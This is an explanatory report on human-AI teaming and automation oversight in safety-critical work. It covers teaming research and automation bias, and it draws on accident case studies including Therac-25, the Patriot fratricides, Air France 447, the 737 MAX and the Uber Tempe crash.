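# Human-AI teams in safety-critical and ethically sensitive work: deployments, failures and lessons

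## What is a human-AI team, and what does it need to work?

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that work on a shared task and whose actions depend on each other. Examples include a driver and a car that steers itself, a radiologist and software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and an engineer and a program that repairs servers while the engineer watches. In safety-critical work, an error can injure or kill someone. In ethically sensitive work, it can deprive someone of their liberty or income. Organisations that bring AI into such work often expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes as well as do the task itself.

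Research on human-AI teams grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and especially out of work on cockpits and industrial plants. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, broadly surveys this research with military operations in mind. The committee judged that a person and an AI system together will do better than either alone only if the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from what it gives them, and control it in time. These conditions concern joint performance, meaning the results of person and AI working together, rather than the accuracy of the AI by itself.

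### Tools, supervision and teams

The committee's test for a team is interdependence. A soldier may rely heavily on a map, but the map has no role of its own and no understanding to share, so the two are not a team. Subordinates who separately report to an officer and wait for orders are not a team either.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the example of a pilot to distinguish automation from autonomy. An autopilot makes sophisticated decisions on which the pilot's life depends, yet the pilot sets its heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The autopilot does something rigid that the pilot can easily verify, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will help when needed. Lyons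 and colleagues concede that, because machines are deterministic, the difference between automation and autonomy depends on the observer.

Supervisory control is an older arrangement in which the machine runs the process while a person sets the goals, watches whether things are going normally, and steps in when they are not. The National Academies committee counts a person supervising an AI aide as one form of team. That seems right for any system that hands work back when it reaches its limits, because the person and the machine then depend equally on each other.

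### Is "team" the right word?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who advocates human-centred AI, thinks "teammate" is the wrong word for AI. He argues that designers may be unable to deliver the "perfect teammate", however appealing it sounds, and that users may end up deceived and disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the person stays in control. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, reports that critics who share his view also object to calling software a "collaborator", because it plays down what only people contribute, above all responsibility. The review also quotes Shneiderman's worry that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they could use the different strengths of computers.

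The National Academies committee granted that these arguments have merit but kept the word. It pointed out that armed forces have long worked with birds and non-human mammals, and that rescuers do not expect a search dog to search the way a person would. The committee also rejected the idea that teammates must be equal in responsibility or authority. It wanted the human in charge, because humans are legally and morally accountable and because they work better when they are engaged. It also advised against giving AI systems human-like features. The two camps therefore barely disagree about responsibility. They still differ in their guesses about how the word affects the people who design and use these systems.

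*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes the comparison with animals further and proposes that people act as "handlers" of AI systems, which it does not regard as agents, at least not yet. Because handlers are responsible for mistakes, the paper argues, they should help troubleshoot and have a broad say in whether and how a system is retrained after it goes wrong. This is a demanding standard, since a driver who is responsible for what a partly automated car does on the road has no say over its software.

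*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human. Across four studies, 1,801 participants judged a morally serious mistake for which responsibility was shared and unclear. The effect apparently arose because they saw the human as the one with real discretion, and it held even when they imagined themselves in the team. Judgments about imagined cases may differ from those of a court or an employer, but these suggest that the danger in talking about teams is that people will blame the human too much, rather than shift blame onto the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

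### Observability, predictability and directability

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that advice such as "communicate effectively" gives engineers almost nothing to implement, and tries to turn teamwork into requirements. It begins with the example of a blind person and a guide dog. The dog navigates because the person cannot see, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. AI aids also create new needs when they meet existing ones. If software reads scans, for example, somebody has to know when to disbelieve it.

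Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this, each of which applies to both the person and the machine. The definitions are theirs, and the examples are simple illustrations.

- Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and surroundings, visible to the other, who must be able to interpret the signals. Example: a delivery robot shows that its battery will not last the return trip.
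- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning. Example: a car always slows before a sharp bend, so a driver who feels no braking knows that something is wrong.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, by an order or by something as slight as a warning. Example: a nurse can tell a hospital robot to wait, and the robot can alert the nurse to a blocked corridor.

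Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which all three properties were missing. A science team was working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch it carry out their commands, had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over it in situations where only the robot could act. Too much information can do as much harm as too little, so the designer's aim is to provide enough of each property to support the work.

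A team still needs all of this when its AI member can talk. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which two people and a software agent controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its crewmates needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The human members then began to behave as the software did, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

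### Autonomy levels, and where the person stands

An autonomy level is how much a system does between the points at which a person takes part. It is low for software that underlines a doubtful word and leaves the decision to a person, and high for an agent that writes, tests and installs a program overnight. The level applies to a particular function rather than a whole machine, which is why the National Academies committee recommends asking "autonomy from whom" and autonomy to do what. For example, a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that act. Autonomy levels also apply to people, and someone who may perform an act only when ordered to has low autonomy for it.

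A human is "in the loop" when they must approve or make each consequential decision, like a doctor who signs every prescription that software drafts. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, like a driver watching a car steer itself. The doctor's typical failure is to sign without thinking, while the driver may intervene too late or not at all.

The National Academies committee uses "on the loop" in another, bleaker sense, only for systems that run too fast, or in volumes too large, for people to follow. Nobody expects the person to intervene before an error occurs, though they may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. It is therefore worth asking an organisation that promises a human on the loop whether that person could prevent the first harm or only stop the second.

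### How the human check weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite other evidence to the contrary. In an error of commission, the person acts on output that is wrong, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's replacement for a correct word. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a writer misses a misspelling that the spell-checker didn't underline. Experiments have measured the effect of wrong advice on professionals' judgments, but errors of omission are harder to spot afterwards because they leave no bad advice to find.

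Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It is partly reasonable, because someone who has checked a thousand correct outputs has learned that checking rarely finds an error. If it continues, it leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who mostly watches loses skill and awareness of the situation. That person is slower to detect a problem and then slower to understand it, so a sudden handover (the transfer of control from machine to person) goes slowly or wrongly. The National Academies committee reproduces what the human factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

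The widely favoured remedy is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. High average accuracy is not enough to achieve this. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the person follows it every time, the person is also right 95 times but has caught none of the errors. To calibrate their reliance, people need some sign, case by case, of which output to doubt. They also need accurate expectations of the system. The National Academies committee proposes measuring an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which a system falls short of what people expected of it. Better software and more modest claims both lower that rate.

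### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the usual way of automating creates these weaknesses. She wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks. In her account, a designer who regards human operators as unreliable tries to eliminate them by automating whatever can be automated, which tends to be the easy and regular part of the work. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

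To take over from automation, operators need skill and a current picture of the plant. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Mental skills decay too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. The takeover also comes when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would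 never acquire them.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator has no way to check those decisions in real time, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

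She suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice where that is impossible, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training that person.

Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other people's studies, and some parts of it apply more widely than others. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare signals on a quiet display. It does not directly describe a clerk approving a steady stream of cases, who is more likely to err through haste or habit. Still, the paper's central point has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a retrospective based on case studies, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

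Machine learning arguably makes the problem worse. The computers Bainbridge wrote about followed rules that somebody had specified. The National Academies committee observes that older decision aids at least performed consistently, whereas a neural network can struggle with data only slightly different from its training data, and people may then have to take on new functions without warning. The tasks left to people now arise at moments that no designer listed in advance. The committee also found limited guidance on how to test human-AI teams at the edge of the AI's abilities.

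### What a second check is worth

The case for pairing a fallible person with a fallible machine rests on a simple piece of arithmetic. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses it to argue that testers should judge an AI system by how much safer it makes the people around it, and not by its accuracy in isolation. Take a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%. If their misses are independent, and the person accepts every flag the AI raises, a hazard slips through only when both miss it:

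0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%.

A mediocre AI has cut misses by more than two thirds. On the same assumptions, a tired person gains even more, since someone who misses half of all hazards on a night shift would miss 15% with this AI.

Now drop the assumptions. The next figures are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose the person has come to lean on the AI, so that they miss 60% of the hazards on which it is silent, and suppose they dismiss 2% of its correct flags. The team's miss rate is then

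0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.194, or 19.4%.

Counted out over 1,000 hazards, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent misses, every flag accepted | Dependent misses, some flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| AI silent (300 hazards) | person misses 60 | person misses 180 |
| AI flags (700 hazards) | person dismisses 0 | person dismisses 14 |
| Team misses | 60 | 194 |

The person working alone would have missed 200, so the AI has barely helped. Nearly all of the loss comes from the silent cases. If the person's miss rate in those cases rose just above 62%, the team would do worse than the person alone.

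The 60% miss rate could also arise without complacency, if the hazards that the AI misses are hard for people too. A fully attentive person could miss 60% of those hazards and about 3% of the rest, and still miss 20% overall. A complacent reviewer needs a reason to keep looking, but if the person and the AI share blind spots, the team needs a different kind of checker.

Radpour calls correlated errors, such as those of people who defer uncritically to a wrong output, the most dangerous regime. Yet the paper maintains that an advisory AI's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, and it treats this as settled when it multiplies the two miss rates to project gains. Whether the errors are unrelated is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a cockpit and a clinic. Past deployments and the experiments run alongside them can help answer it.

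## What did automation failures before machine learning show?

Some of the most detailed evidence about people supervising machines comes from systems that used no machine learning. Engineers had written the rules these systems followed, so after an accident investigators could often work out what the machine did, what its operators could see and how long they had to act. Four such failures, involving a radiotherapy machine, an air defence system and two airliners, support Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people to watch a process and step in when it goes wrong. A system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground has a much better record, largely because it does not rely on a pilot to check it.

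### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six people. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no authority officially investigated the accidents, so accounts rely on public documents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the most detail on two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, tracked down the fault.

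The centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of the prescribed "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields so quickly that one part of the software, which had already registered the data as complete, did not read the correction. Another part did read it and moved the equipment in the beam's path to the electron position. The machine was set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons, and the software apparently had no check for the mismatch. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on an area about a centimetre across.

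The operator's screen showed "verified" and "beam ready" before the beam fired. Afterwards it showed "Malfunction 54", a "treatment pause", and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. A sheet on the side of the machine listed the code as "dose input 2", and the centre had no other explanation of it. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The patient was in a shielded room, and neither the video nor the audio monitor worked that day. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again, and he died five months later.

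Operators routinely pressed "P" because the machine stopped so often. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, the key would resume treatment up to five times before the machine required a full reset. One operator involved in an overdose testified that stoppages were so common that she had become insensitive to them. Her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator in Hamilton, Ontario, showed the same habit in July 1985. According to *Accident Accounts*, the screen displayed "no dose" and the operator repeated the treatment command four times after the first attempt.

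The Tyler machine delivered the first dose in less than a second, then waited for the operator's keystroke for as long as she wanted. A more suspicious operator could therefore have prevented only the second dose. Three weeks later she made the same quick correction for another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she heard the machine make a loud noise and ran in after a single dose, but the patient still died.

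After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. After the second, Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Leveson and Turner conclude that the coding error mattered less than the decision to rely on software for safety. The older Therac-20 is good evidence for this. It contained the same bug, and students at a Chicago radiation school triggered it repeatedly, but independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses. AECL's later changes to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse.

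### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which puts the human in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

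The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its flight profile met the criteria for such a missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide. The aircraft also did not reply to Patriot's electronic "friend or foe" query. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown.

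The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of what had gone wrong, but he gives this figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably better. The board also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's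 flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed in April. A ballistic missile appeared on the display, and the battalion tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

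Accounts of what the radar detected differ. Hawley writes that interference had produced a false track and that the missile found the jet when it reached that spot. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Hawley also described the jet as misclassified in his own 2007 report, so the official version seems more reliable on that point, though it does not contradict his account of the order.

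The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that it disciplined nobody. The contributory factors listed by the RAF board included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and isolation, and the aircraft's transponder. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that a largely automatic system with operators trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The board also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of those missiles did any damage.

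The same record therefore yields two very different error rates:

- 2 shootings in 41,000 friendly sorties, or about 0.005%
- 2 shootings in 11 engagements by US units, or about 18%

The system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so nearly one launch in five hit an ally. (These figures count launches, so they leave out any false tracks that crews dismissed.) Crews could therefore learn very little from the classifier's average accuracy about how far to trust a missile symbol when one appeared.

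Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the information never reached operator training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for it, and no test checked whether they could. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles for a decline in officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

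The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during a later test of upgraded software and a new command post. Hawley reported that the test crews had not been trained well enough. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Air France 447

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had to judge whether the automation was right, the pilots of Air France 447 had to take over after it stopped. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the speed readings then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic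 protections. Up to this point the automation had arguably responded appropriately, since it stopped flying the aircraft when its data became unreliable.

According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain of Air France 447 had left the cockpit and two co-pilots were at the controls. They noticed a problem with the airspeed but never connected it to the procedure for that problem. Their control inputs destabilised the aircraft and it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the crew never diagnosed the stall.

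The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the aircraft went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, and that all 228 people aboard died.

The BEA attributed the pilots' excessive inputs to the "startle effect" and the emotional shock of losing the autopilot, in a passage that FlightGlobal quotes. It added that they lacked training in the delicate handling an airliner needs at high altitude. The BEA inferred the startle, because flight recorders store control movements and voices but not states of mind. The training gap is easier to establish, and it was not unique to this crew, whose training met the regulatory standards. Airbus and Air France already knew about deficiencies in the probes and had begun replacing them two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing problem and decided against making replacement mandatory.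 The BEA recommended better training and, according to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Air France 447's automation, which handed over control, a Boeing 737 MAX function called MCAS kept intervening while the pilots were flying. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when it calculated, from a single sensor, that the nose was too high. MCAS acted on false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. The first crash killed 189 people (KALW, 2019), and nobody survived the second.

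Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS before the first crash. According to *Flying*, the company gave them no specific training because it expected a malfunction to look like runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the aircraft's pitch setting keeps changing by itself. Instead, the pilots faced several alarms and alerts at once, and the most important problem was hard to pick out.

Both planes crashed within minutes of take-off. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly without delay.

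The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that the pilots had not responded as assumed. Boeing's safety assessment and simulator tests had not evaluated how a combination of alerts might affect a pilot's choice of procedure. The NTSB also faulted guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, for allowing manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction about multiple alerts. It recommended tests that include every alert a fault can set off. The criticism applies to the test as much as to the aircraft, because a pilot who handles an isolated fault well in a simulator may not recognise the same fault when it sets off several alerts.

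### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also moves an aircraft's controls without waiting for the pilot. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot may be disoriented, fixed on a target or unconscious from high g-forces, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

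The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. If a crash is imminent, it starts pulling the aircraft up "at the last instant". Defence Blog reports that it runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. Air Combat Command's design rule is that it should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground. Acting this late avoids interrupting fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose. A system that intervened early would give them a reason to turn it off.

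The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the company updated its count later. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of what was then considered the fourth confirmed save. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, but the pilot in the video was unconscious while the jet was diving, which is strong evidence that the system prevented that crash. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is harder to assess, because neither organisation's count includes unnecessary activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent.

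MCAS and Auto GCAS both acted without the pilot's request, but a false reading led MCAS to point an airliner at the ground, while a false alarm from Auto GCAS would usually make a fighter climb. Auto GCAS also has an easier problem than Patriot did, because terrain is mapped and doesn't move, whereas a descending jet can resemble a missile. The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence for automatic action when the danger is well defined and the response is fairly safe, but weaker evidence for anything broader.

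### How the checks failed

The Tyler operator's keystroke had become a habituated confirmation, an approval that someone gives so often that they no longer consider refusing it. It still looked like a safety check because treatment could not continue without it. If she had spent five minutes investigating each of 40 stoppages in a day, she would have lost more than three hours, and on nearly every previous occasion she would have found nothing dangerous, so her habit was not simple carelessness. A second confirmation key would probably have become a habit too. Fewer false stops, and a message that distinguished a possible overdose from a minor fault, would have given her a reason to hesitate.

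A different problem came from hidden modes, where a machine's internal state changes what an action will do and the person acting does not know or remember that state. The Patriot order is the clearest example, since the officer meant "ready" as "prepare" but the order made the equipment fire. The Therac-25 displayed "verified" while its parts were set for different treatments, and the first MAX crew was flying with a function nobody had told them about. Johnson and colleagues would call this a lack of observability. Training helps only if it covers the hidden state, and these operators' training did not.

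The Air France pilots had more than four times as long as the Patriot crew and did no better, so lack of time alone does not explain these failures. Time was useful only once someone understood what was happening, and nobody in that cockpit ever did. Designers who promise a human supervisor 30 or 60 seconds therefore need to know how much of that time the person will spend working out what is wrong. No supervisor can react fast enough to some dangers, such as a dose delivered in under a second, so protection against them has to be automatic.

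The designers and regulators also relied on untested assumptions about people. Patriot's developers expected operators to catch misclassified tracks, and Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault amid other alarms. Both expectations could have been tested before deployment. Hawley writes that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make quite well, though not when or how often. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team told him his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is weak evidence because it is a single anecdote that flatters Hawley, but it fits the test results the Army already had.

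### What does not carry over to AI

All of these were fixed-function systems. Hager could reproduce Malfunction 54 once he had learned to type quickly enough, and AECL could fit a circuit that blocked the whole class of overdose. The RAF board could recommend tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles because the existing ones were written down. A machine-learning model usually has no such list of criteria to correct. It may give different answers to the same question, and retraining it to fix one error can change its behaviour in other cases. A successful test of such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it will handle the next case correctly.

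In a 2026 opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, accepts that AI's probabilistic behaviour is new in high-stakes settings. But he argues that AI is still software inside a system of people and procedures, and that such systems fail in familiar ways. He mainly compares it to the Therac-25. He exaggerates a little when he says operators restarted the machine "dozens or hundreds of times a day", since the highest figure in Leveson and Turner's sidebar is 40 malfunctions on some days at one clinic. The comparison still works for a person whose only job is to approve a machine's proposals. It works less well for spotting errors, because the Therac-25 stopped and displayed a code. AI software often gives no sign that a plausible answer is wrong, so the user has to find the error in the answer itself.

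The operators were also trained professionals who used one machine for one purpose. Many people who now supervise AI, such as owners of partly automated cars, have no comparable training, so they may be slower to understand a failure. But training did not protect the Patriot crews from error, because their drills rewarded speed and trust in the machine. Untrained users may start with less confidence in the machine, but they can develop the same trust after months of correct outputs.

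## Why do people supervising automated cars fail to step in?

Many automated cars rely on a human on the loop, who may be a paid test operator, the car's owner, or an employee in an office watching a video feed. Investigators can often establish what this person did in the last seconds before a crash, because the car keeps a log and sometimes has a camera pointed at the driver's seat.

### The Tempe crash

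On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a detailed timeline. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving software. One operator sat at the wheel, and Uber's rules required her to keep her hands just above it and her foot just above the brake. Before leaving the garage, she put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account with a video service streamed a television show for the whole trip.

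| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Drives normally | Looks down towards the console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; classed as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Class changes to "other", assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Class changes to vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
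| 2.6 | 44.6 | Class changes to bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Class changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
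| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Steers left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. However, whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it had no past movement from which to predict her path. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

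The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the delay had begun. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely.

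The NTSB criticised this design, but removing the delay alone would have made little difference to the impact speed. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her, at about 35 mph instead of 39.

Uber had given up more protection by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down even at a late stage gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were Volvo's own simulations, and they assumed perfect sensors. However, a British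 test centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course and also found that the car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, according to the NTSB. This operator had looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

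The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she was already streaming a show before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not gradually fade as laboratory studies of vigilance describe. Complacency more plausibly explains why it seemed safe to start watching.

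The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's limited oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, contributed too. (Prosecutors later charged the operator and not the company.)

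Uber had good reason to expect this kind of lapse. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using their phones and fired nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely looked at video from the operator-facing cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars, leaving one person to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

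### What a hand on the wheel measures

Owners of partly automated cars don't have three weeks of training or a supervisor. Most of these cars have Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road constantly. Tesla sells two such systems. Autopilot mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and drives on city streets.

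For years Tesla monitored drivers mainly by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for long enough, the car displayed a warning and then sounded one. This check can miss a hand that rests too lightly on the wheel, and a driver can pass it while reading a message or by hanging a weight on the wheel.

The limits of this method became clear in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. He may still have been watching the road with his hands in his lap, but the car kept driving whether he was or not. The NTSB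 blamed the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and also faulted Tesla's design for letting him disengage for so long. It concluded that steering torque was a poor measure of whether a driver was engaged.

Another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018, without injuring anyone. E&E News reported in *Feds: Tesla's Autopilot design at fault in crash* that Tesla responded to the NTSB's criticism by saying drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". The company also said it had changed when the system warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It later began using a camera inside the car to check where drivers were looking.

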